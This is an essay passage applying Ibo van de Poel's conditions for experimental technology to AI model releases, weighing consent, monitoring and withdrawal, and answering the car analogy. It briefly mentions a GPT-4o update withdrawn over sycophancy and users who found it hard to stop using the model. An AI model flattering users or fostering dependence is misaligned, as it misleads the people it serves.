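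In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. He argues that introducing such a technology is a social experiment. Medical researchers need each subject's informed consent, but van de Poel thinks this standard doesn't transfer well to whole societies, because one person could block everyone else and nobody can fully inform people about risks that are still unknown.

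He proposes 16 conditions instead. They require that the experimenters have no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and that they contain the risks, monitor the results, scale up deliberately and be able to stop. They also require that the people exposed to the danger know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. He also asks for extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm.

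AI releases meet the first group of conditions best. Developers who host their own models can monitor and withdraw them, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, and they often release in stages. Releases meet the condition that there be no other way to learn less well, since OpenAI could have tested that update for sycophancy beforehand. Developers who publish a model's weights can't meet the condition that a release can be stopped.

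The second group is harder to meet. Users usually know that they are talking to a chatbot and can leave, although some of GPT-4o's users found that difficult. A job applicant may not know that an employer uses AI to sort applications, and a clerk can't opt out of a labour market that AI has changed. Elected governments have passed laws on AI, but in most cases no public body approves a particular model before release. Services Australia had no chance to meet or refuse any conditions, because it became part of an OpenAI evaluation it didn't know about.

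Defenders of faster release can reply that companies also launch ordinary products without everyone's agreement. Nobody asked pedestrians to approve the car, and requiring universal consent would have stopped most useful inventions. Delay also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients whom a better diagnostic system would have helped.

Van de Poel doesn't demand everyone's consent, though this would be a sound objection if he did. Pedestrians have had other protections, such as speed limits, driving tests, compulsory insurance and courts that award damages, and they can influence all of these as voters. Most of these protections came after cars had started killing people, which is a reason to set up their equivalents for AI earlier. The comparison with cars also assumes that a company is selling a product. The Medicare breach was more like a manufacturer testing a prototype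 on somebody else's land without asking, then taking 84 days to tell the owner.
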